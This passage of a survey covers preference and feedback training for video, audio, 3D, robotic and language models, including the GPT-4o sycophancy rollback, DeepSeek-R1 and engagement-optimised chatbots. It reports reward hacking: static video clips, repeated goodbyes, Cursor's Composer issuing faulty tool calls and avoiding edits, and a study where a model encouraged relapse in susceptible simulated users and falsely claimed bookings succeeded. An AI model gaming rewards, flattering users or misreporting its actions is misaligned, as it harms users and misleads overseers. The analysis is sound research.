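They trained the open model HunyuanVideo on VideoReward's visual and motion scores. The visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, which they report as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the 181% gain to 22%. Artists also preferred the trained model's clips in a test on 200 prompts, which is better evidence of improvement.

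VideoReward's score for matching the prompt was too unstable to train on, so the researchers left it out, and nothing else in the reward kept the clips faithful to the prompt. In their image experiments, training FLUX on a human-preference score alone lowered its result on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a reward for matching the text raised it to 0.687.

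### Why a nearly still clip can win

A reward for video can favor clips in which little happens, because their frames can be sharp, the subject keeps its shape and nothing jerks. Suppose the prompt is "a dog runs along a beach" and the reward is the average of scores for image quality, smoothness and match with the prompt. A clip of a running dog with slightly smeared legs might get 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.7. A clip of a dog standing on the beach might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. Training on this reward would gradually lead the model to generate videos with less motion.

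*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a small version of Wan2.1, an open video model. Over 1,000 steps of training against a fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while "dynamic degree", the share of test clips with substantial motion, fell from 68% to 28%. The score for the subject's consistency from frame to frame rose from 96.4 to 97.6, as one would expect if the subject moved less. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2.

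Reward models built for still images are especially likely to reduce motion in generated video. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying ImageReward to random frames of a video cut a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points, compared with applying it only to the last frame. ImageReward scores one picture at a time, so its scores cannot reflect movement between frames.

A reward model that processes the whole clip can have the same weakness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), people compared clips with versions whose motion the researchers had altered, for example by holding frames. An existing motion-quality scorer matched the majority's choice only 23% of the time, while a new one that also received information about changes between frames matched it 87% of the time. The test had only 100 trials. In the same study, fine-tuning an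 editing model on an ordinary combined reward removed 61% of the motion, while a score for matching the text improved.

Su and colleagues used a reward model that scores the compressed, half-denoised clip. This avoids decoding frames but makes the reward easier to exploit, because small changes to the compressed numbers can raise the score and nobody looks at the noisy versions where this happens. When they trained on this reward without also training on real videos, the clips began to blur after about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100, too quickly for raters to supply new comparisons.

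Their remedy needs no new labels during training. After every change to the generator, they update the reward model on the generator's latest clips. The reward model learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and bad real ones, such as static footage, so realism alone does not earn a high score. The generator only has to match the score of a comparable real video and gets no extra reward for exceeding it. With this method, dynamic degree rose to 87% and the VBench total rose from 84.0 to 84.9, though image quality stayed below the original model's.

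### Pass or fail

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, traced some reward hacking to the way people label videos and to the Bradley–Terry loss. Their annotators marked single clips as pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects or match with the prompt, instead of comparing clips. In a test with five annotators, people agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% on comparisons. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures were 0.49 and 0.35, a smaller advantage for pass or fail.

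This does not contradict the VideoReward finding that comparisons worked better than scores from 1 to 5. Deciding whether a clip deserves a 3 or a 4 is more subjective than checking whether a person in it has three arms.

To train a reward model, Lian and colleagues paired clips that passed with clips that failed, even if the prompts differed. The ordinary loss pushes the scores of passing clips above those of failing clips but doesn't limit how much scores differ among the passing clips. The reward model can therefore give extremely high scores, which the researchers call reward spikes, to passing clips that share some irrelevant feature. A generator trained on these scores will move towards that feature.

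They flattened the spikes by also pairing passes with each other and treating each such pair as a tie:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. The method never treats two failures as a tie, since one may be much worse than the other.

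The resulting model correctly predicted 78% of the plausibility and deformity labels in the researchers' own test and 80% on clips from other companies' generators. Its accuracy in judging how well clips matched their prompts fell from 79% in the researchers' test to 60% on the outside clips, about the same as an older model's.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment further, into 64 yes-or-no questions per video, such as whether the camera is stable. Annotators agreed on 89% of the answers. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, so anyone can see which ones raised it. For DPO, the researchers kept only pairs in which one clip was at least as good as the other on every dimension, which stops a model from learning to trade motion for sharpness.

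They also found that reward models made for images predicted people's choices well on two-second clips but much less well on six-second ones. On the longer clips, the best image model reached 62.5%, compared with 72.1% for VisionReward. However, these reward models tend to score best on their own projects' tests. VisionReward scored only 67.6% on VideoReward's test, and VideoReward scored 54.4% on SoliReward's test of plausibility and deformity. On an outside benchmark of older clips, VideoReward and VisionReward scored nearly the same, at 72.9% and 72.4%.

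### Seedance and other released video models

ByteDance has described preference training for its Seedance generators in more detail than most developers of commercial video models. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) explains that annotators picked the best and worst clips on one dimension at a time, and that the best clip had to be at least as good as the worst on the remaining dimensions. Prompts came from training data and online users.

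ByteDance trained three reward models. One scores how well a video matches the prompt and how stable its structure is, another scores motion, and the third scores the beauty of selected frames. The motion model rewards large, lively movement as well as the absence of artifacts, which discourages static videos. ByteDance had also removed mostly static clips from the base model's training data.

ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 with a method similar to ReFL, passing gradients from the reward models back into the generator. It reports that this worked better than DPO, PPO or GRPO. It repeated the training with updated reward models, and published rising reward curves and example images but no human comparison of the model before and after this stage. *RewardDance* (2025) gives the finished model an average score of 1.66 for matching text, against 1.63 for Google's Veo 3, a difference too small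 to be much evidence about the training.

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) extends the rewards to sound quality, because the model generates video and audio together. Its developers noticed that several leading models produced slow motion, which looks stable but lifeless, so they began to measure liveliness separately. They did not investigate whether preference training had caused the slow motion.

In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that evaluators tried to tell the model's clips from real footage, and that ByteDance used the results in its aesthetic tuning. In April the model led Arena's text-to-video ranking with a score of 1450, ahead of Veo 3.1 at 1371. The architecture had changed too, so the ranking does not show how much human feedback contributed.

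Other developers describe different recipes:

- *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO on human choices between the model's own clips. As the model improves, those clips become outdated, so a reward model judges new ones and people periodically supply fresh labels to retrain it.
- *TeleBoost* puts supervised fine-tuning first, then GRPO on automatic scores, and leaves DPO on human preferences for last, to cover overall impressions that are hard to turn into a formula.
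- *Avatar V* (2026), about a generator of talking avatars, describes a final RLHF stage with rewards for likeness, natural motion and visual quality, plus a KL penalty. People also label pairs for DPO.

### Music, sound effects and speech

Listeners have to hear two pieces of music one after the other to compare them, and music has no feature as easy to check as the number of objects in an image. Google's MusicRL, published in 2024, was the first prominent attempt to train a music generator on human feedback. It started from MusicLM, which Google had opened to the public. Google trained one version with two rewards: a reward model trained on listeners' ratings of sound quality, and an automatic measure of how well the music matched the prompt. For another version, the reward came from about 300,000 choices that MusicLM's users had made between two clips.

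Raters preferred both versions to MusicLM, and they liked a model trained on both sources best. Sound quality and match with the prompt explained only part of people's choices, so the user comparisons contained information that the other rewards did not. The data came from a public product, but the trained model was a research demonstration.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *TuneJury* that ratings are a weak basis for a music reward because listeners use the scale differently and each listener's scale drifts between sessions. A comparison avoids this because the listener judges both clips by the same standard.

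A small reward model for music, trained on about 17,500 pairs from four public collections, predicted 70.9% of choices on a held-out test. The collections included anonymous votes, paid comparisons and ratings by professional musicians. Accuracy was 67.4% on the largest collection, which supplied most of the test, and 90.8% on pairs built from clear gaps in the musicians' ratings. Listeners in one collection never saw the prompts, so their choices reflect how the music sounded rather than whether it matched the prompt.

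The model was right about 97% of the time when the gap between two clips' scores was large, but did no better than chance when the scores were almost the same. Developers can therefore discard pairs with similar scores.

Kim and colleagues then optimised the output of two music generators against this reward, and the reward rose for both. TangoFlux's music, which had scored poorly, also became more like real music and matched the prompt better. Music from a small version of Stable Audio Open, which had started with a higher score, got worse on both of those measures. Optimising against a reward seems safer for repairing obvious faults than for polishing output that is already good, though two generators are a small sample.

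Tango 2, a 2024 model that generates sound effects and other audio, was trained with Diffusion-DPO. No person chose between the clips, so the training counts as AI feedback under this report's definitions. Its developers created losing examples by, for instance, altering the prompt so that a sound was missing or in the wrong order. They then selected pairs with the help of an automatic measure of how well the audio matched the text.

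Released speech synthesisers are also trained with methods named for human preferences, but with programs supplying the feedback. Alibaba's report on CosyVoice 2, whose weights anyone can download, describes DPO on pairs ranked by two programs. One transcribes the speech and counts the wrong words, and the other measures how closely the voice resembles the target speaker. ByteDance's report on Seed-TTS describes reinforcement learning with similar measures. These measures detect slurred words and a voice that drifts from the target speaker's, but not an unsuitable tone, such as a cheerful reading of bad news.

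Researchers have started to collect human judgments of speech and of video with sound. SpeechJudge applies preference learning to the naturalness of speech. For *SyncReward* (2026), professional annotators judged whether the sound in generated videos matched the picture.

### 3D objects and faces

People usually judge a 3D object from pictures, which can hide a fault on the far side. The best-known example is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god, in which a generated animal has a face on every side. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as exploiting a judge that is shown only flat images, since each view looks fine by itself.

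DreamReward, a 2024 research system, used a reward model trained on about 25,000 expert comparisons to score several views of a 3D object together. Many generators of the time built each object separately, adjusting its shape until pictures of it resembled an image diffusion model's output. DreamReward also used its reward model's scores to guide these adjustments, so human preferences influenced each object as it was being built.

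Meta used human preferences to train SAM 3D, a model released in November 2025 that reconstructs objects in 3D from a single photograph. Annotators chose the best of several candidate shapes for each object. Meta used the chosen shapes for supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO with the rejected shapes as the losing examples. People immediately notice faults such as a missing bottom or a lopsided chair, which the ordinary training loss gives little weight. Meta reports that people preferred SAM 3D's reconstructions to those of other systems by at least five to one. This result reflects the whole training process and its unusually large dataset.

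Many facial performances can fit the same speech, but developers usually train face-animation models to copy a recorded performance with as little error as possible. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to raise an eyebrow by one unit or leave it alone. Raising it by half a unit always gives a squared error of 0.25, while raising it fully or not at all gives an average of 0.5. The training therefore favours an in-between movement that no real speaker made, and the faces tend to look stiff.

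*FMReward* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single recording with human choices. Because differences between faces are subtle, annotators compared animations two at a time, judging 65,574 pairs, each set to the same audio. They had to pass a short test before they started, and some pairs left out head movement so that they could concentrate on the face. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices, then used a version of ReFL that alternates between the reward and the original training loss to limit overfitting. They report better perceptual quality, but only for a research model they had built themselves.

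### Robots and scientific models

In the 2017 robot experiments, people compared clips of a robot's behaviour. Newer robot policies are often generative models. Some use diffusion to produce a sequence of movements, and vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their rewards now mostly come from sources other than human comparisons. Ma and colleagues describe a shift towards verifiable rewards as diffusion models spread into robotics and science.

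Robots are usually judged by whether they complete the task. A 2024 method called DPPO applies PPO to diffusion policies, mainly in simulation, where a program can check whether a robot has joined two furniture parts. DPPO uses much the same mathematics as DDPO does for images, but its reward does not include human preferences.

Some systems combine human demonstrations and corrections with a reward based on performance. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described training its π*0.6 model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People demonstrated the tasks and took over by remote control when the robot went wrong. These corrections are human feedback in the everyday sense, but the model learns from them as examples of what to do, not as choices between two attempts. The reward depended on whether an attempt succeeded and how long it took. The company reports that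 this training more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks.

*Wan-R1* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to improve a video model's reasoning, with verifiable rewards that depend on whether the clip solves the problem rather than on how it looks.

People can seldom tell by looking whether a molecule will work. AliDiff, a 2024 method for designing drug-like molecules, trains a diffusion model on preference pairs in which the preferred molecule is the one calculated to bind more strongly to its target protein. ProteinDPO, from the same year, applies DPO to a model that designs proteins, using pairs in which the preferred protein was more stable in laboratory measurements.

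## User reactions in live products as a training signal, 2023–2026

Developers ask paid raters to judge a model's outputs. Once a model is part of a product, its users also react to what it produces by pressing a thumbs-up button, accepting a suggestion, clicking an advertisement or coming back the next day. Developers can turn these reactions into a reward with the methods already described. Clicks and accepted suggestions are implicit feedback. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, but nobody has told the user what standard to apply or asked them to check the answer first.

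Unlike paid raters, customers wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. They also supply more reactions than any paid team could, at almost no cost to the company. But the people who react are not a random sample. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the Meta AI assistant put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, and that the hearts cluster in areas such as emotional bonding and personal writing. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's messages belong to companionship chats and 1% of those get a heart, compared with 0.05% of other messages. The overall rate would be about 0.1%, and companionship chats would supply about half the hearts.

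Most users react before they have followed the advice or discovered the error. The company also earns money when people click, stay or subscribe, so the reward may be the same metric managers use to judge the product. A paid rater following a written guideline can mark down an answer that a customer would enjoy, but a reward based on clicks has no such correction.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

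Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behavior. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The reward model was a version of GPT-2.

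The researchers labelled replies automatically. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In another, it counted as good unless the user pressed the button for a new reply. The app then used best-of-$n$ sampling with four replies per message, so GPT-J's weights did not change. The table compares three reward models with no reward model in a 30-day test on new users.

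| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back, so conversation length and return visits are different measures of engagement. In other tests, the best system lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Users' one-to-four-star ratings were less useful for training. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%.

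Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They did not measure whether the conversations benefited users. Conversation length also depends on more than the quality of replies, since one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

Meta's experiment used heart reactions instead of conversation length as its training signal. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would leave a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from paid annotators. They tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on at least a million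 prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many, so the smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain than it looks.

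The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Meta's reward favoured replies that left users happy at the end of a conversation, whereas Chai's had favoured replies that kept them talking.

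The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Hearts mainly measured tone, and the trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

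The best-known failure of training on user reactions involved ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

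Within days, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory, which carries information between conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

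Adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make flattering answers score higher than candid ones, even if the primary reward keeps its full weight. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs reward gives them 0 and 1.5. If $w$ is the weight on the thumbs reward, the candid answer scores 2 in total and the flattering one scores $1 + 1.5w$. The candid answer scores higher when $w = 0.5$ (2 to 1.75), but the flattering one scores higher when $w = 1$ (2.5 to 2). OpenAI has not published its actual rewards or weights.

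Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users given the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that these users were also more likely to return daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that team had raised the same objection. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

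By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

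- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models early
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations
- revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

### What the explanations leave open

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and used words such as "likely". It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

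It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first explanation describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as OpenAI's normal practice, while the second describes the thumbs data as an additional reward in this update. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had also learned in large part from users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals reportedly improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

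The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic, so some of the problem predates the April release. Laboratory studies had also found that paid raters sometimes prefer agreement, so the older rewards may have had the same bias.

The consequences are just as hard to attribute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show what any particular reward caused, and the April version was live for only a few days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside psychiatrists judged it better at recognising mental health problems.

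Some users found the safer version cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that it was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had changed its tests, but it still had commercial reasons to want an appealing chatbot.

### Clicks on advertisements

In advertising, a viewer's reaction is close to what the business wants. Meta offers advertisers a tool that writes several versions of their text and lets them choose which to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a new model for this tool, on the share of viewers who clicked (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

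Many advertisers had already tested several texts with the same picture and audience. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the pairs. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using PPO with the usual KL penalty, and added a length penalty because the texts otherwise grew too long.

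For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others, a relative gain of 6.7%. The data are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, but did not create more advertisements.

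The comparison model had neither reinforcement learning nor click data, so the test cannot separate their effects. Some of the gain may also come from the extra versions, because Meta's delivery system favours the best-performing text and had more versions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues would rather have trained on purchases, but these are too rare to give a clear signal. A click shows that the text attracted someone, but that person may not have bought anything or been glad to have read it.

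### Accepted and rejected code

The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model that makes these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trained the model in 2025 to suggest edits less often when they would be unwelcome.

In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

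$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to stay silent below that point, without a separate program to filter its suggestions. Cursor released updated models several times a day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to collect users' reactions to each one, so the training data came from almost the latest version.

The resulting model became Cursor's default. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), while users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

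According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It also began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code.

By March 2026, Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it with automatic tests. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may itself have pleased users.

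Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model issued a faulty command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples could not lower its reward, the model learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting these examples as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

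### Llama 4 and public votes

Public voting sites sit between paid rating and ordinary use. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Companies advertise their Chatbot Arena rankings, so they have a reason to please the site's voters even if they never train on the votes.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put it second on the site. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download and whose answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Meta said little about how it had tuned the experimental version,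 so the case is evidence of tuning for voters' tastes but not of training on their votes.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a critique led by the AI company Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before the launch. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody trains on the feedback. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena disputed parts of the critique and defended private testing as a way to find out which version people prefer.

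That defence has some merit, since voters did like the experimental model's answers. But people vote quickly, and long, lively answers make a good first impression. When Arena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the site's voters often favoured agreement with invalid moral or personal claims, which is another reason to be wary of tuning for them. The experimental model's ranking is also of little use to people who receive a different model.

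### Training that singles out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update affected everyone, so people noticed it quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on user ratings could produce harmful behaviour towards only a few people.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024) reports experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through safety training. Other models played the users and rated its answers. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), uses individual answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In one setting, users talked to the model as a therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement to act on these urges, and the model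 learned to give it. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible. The model's background information described these users as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else suitable advice. The effect did not depend on the exact wording of the descriptions.

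Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful answer, which earns $+1$ from them and $-1$ from everyone else. If the model cannot tell users apart, the average reward is $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, and training discourages the answer. If the conversation reveals who is susceptible, the answer earns $+1$ with those users. In the penalised objective from the first section, the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so the reactions of the other 98% do not discourage the model from giving susceptible users the harmful answer. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

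The usual precautions worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little for the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. For bookings, it stopped the trained model from lying but led it to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and when only 2% of users had been susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model.

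Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they instructed to reward harmful answers in certain situations. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The study is good evidence of what training does when such feedback exists, and the same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It did not measure how many real users give such feedback.

### Flattery that people trust

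Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people on average. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

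In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how participants who were endorsed differed from those who were criticised.

| Measure | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
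|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect if they already had firm views. In those discussions, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it affected their judgment just as much. A neutral tone did not reduce the effect either.

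Participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. On these questions, a company that trained its model for high ratings or return visits would therefore reward the answers that left people less willing to make amends.

The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check what people later did.

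*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimated that severe cases occurred in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. According to The Decoder, moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, but ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote.

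### What live feedback can catch

There are also strong arguments for using live feedback. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Users also know whether an answer solved their problem, and OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Meta's experiments, the reward model trained on hearts also predicted how later models would perform. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The reward model is therefore useful for checking a new version before release, but only for what hearts measure.

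Jackson and colleagues make the case most strongly for code, where developers can simulate a programmer's computer well enough for training but can't do the same for the programmer. They also argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but that condition is hard to meet. In both of Composer's exploits, the reward did not reflect the problem, and Cursor's engineers had to correct it.

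The GPT-4o update shows the difference between using live feedback to find faults and using it as a reward. Within days of widespread use, people's complaints exposed a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed, and engineers could work out from the complaints what was wrong. The thumbs ratings and A/B tests, however, had favoured the faulty model. A company can collect customers' reactions to find failures and still leave them out of the reward, or give them a small weight beside other measures, as Meta did in its milder version.

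Measuring users' reactions later helps only if the later measure reflects the outcome. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on them, and Chai increased them without learning whether its users were better off. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the code is more informative, because by then the programmer has usually had a chance to run it. Companies have no such record for advice about a quarrel or an illness, so they would have to ask users how it turned out.

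## Language models after verifiable rewards, 2025–2026

A program can check the answer to a sum, so it can supply the reward without a person judging the output. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its o1 model, showed how far reinforcement learning could raise a model's mathematics scores, and other developers soon built their post-training around checkable problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses a common view when it calls verifiable rewards an improvement on RLHF that dispenses with human feedback, which is true of the reward for a sum or a coding exercise. Developers still need a way to judge the other things a finished assistant has to do, such as writing letters, explaining things and turning down some requests.

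### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented example is R1, which DeepSeek released for anyone to download in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe an experimental version, R1-Zero. The researchers trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared their rewards. A program gave equally weighted rewards for correctness (a correct final answer or code that passed its tests) and for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

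Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. No rater had rewarded length, though GRPO's bias towards long answers may have contributed to the increase. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models in this stage because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

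R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, none of which cost it any reward. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages to fix this:

1. supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style
2. reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language
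3. more supervised fine-tuning, on selected outputs from the model and on general material such as writing
4. reinforcement learning on checkable problems and general requests, with reward models scoring the general ones.

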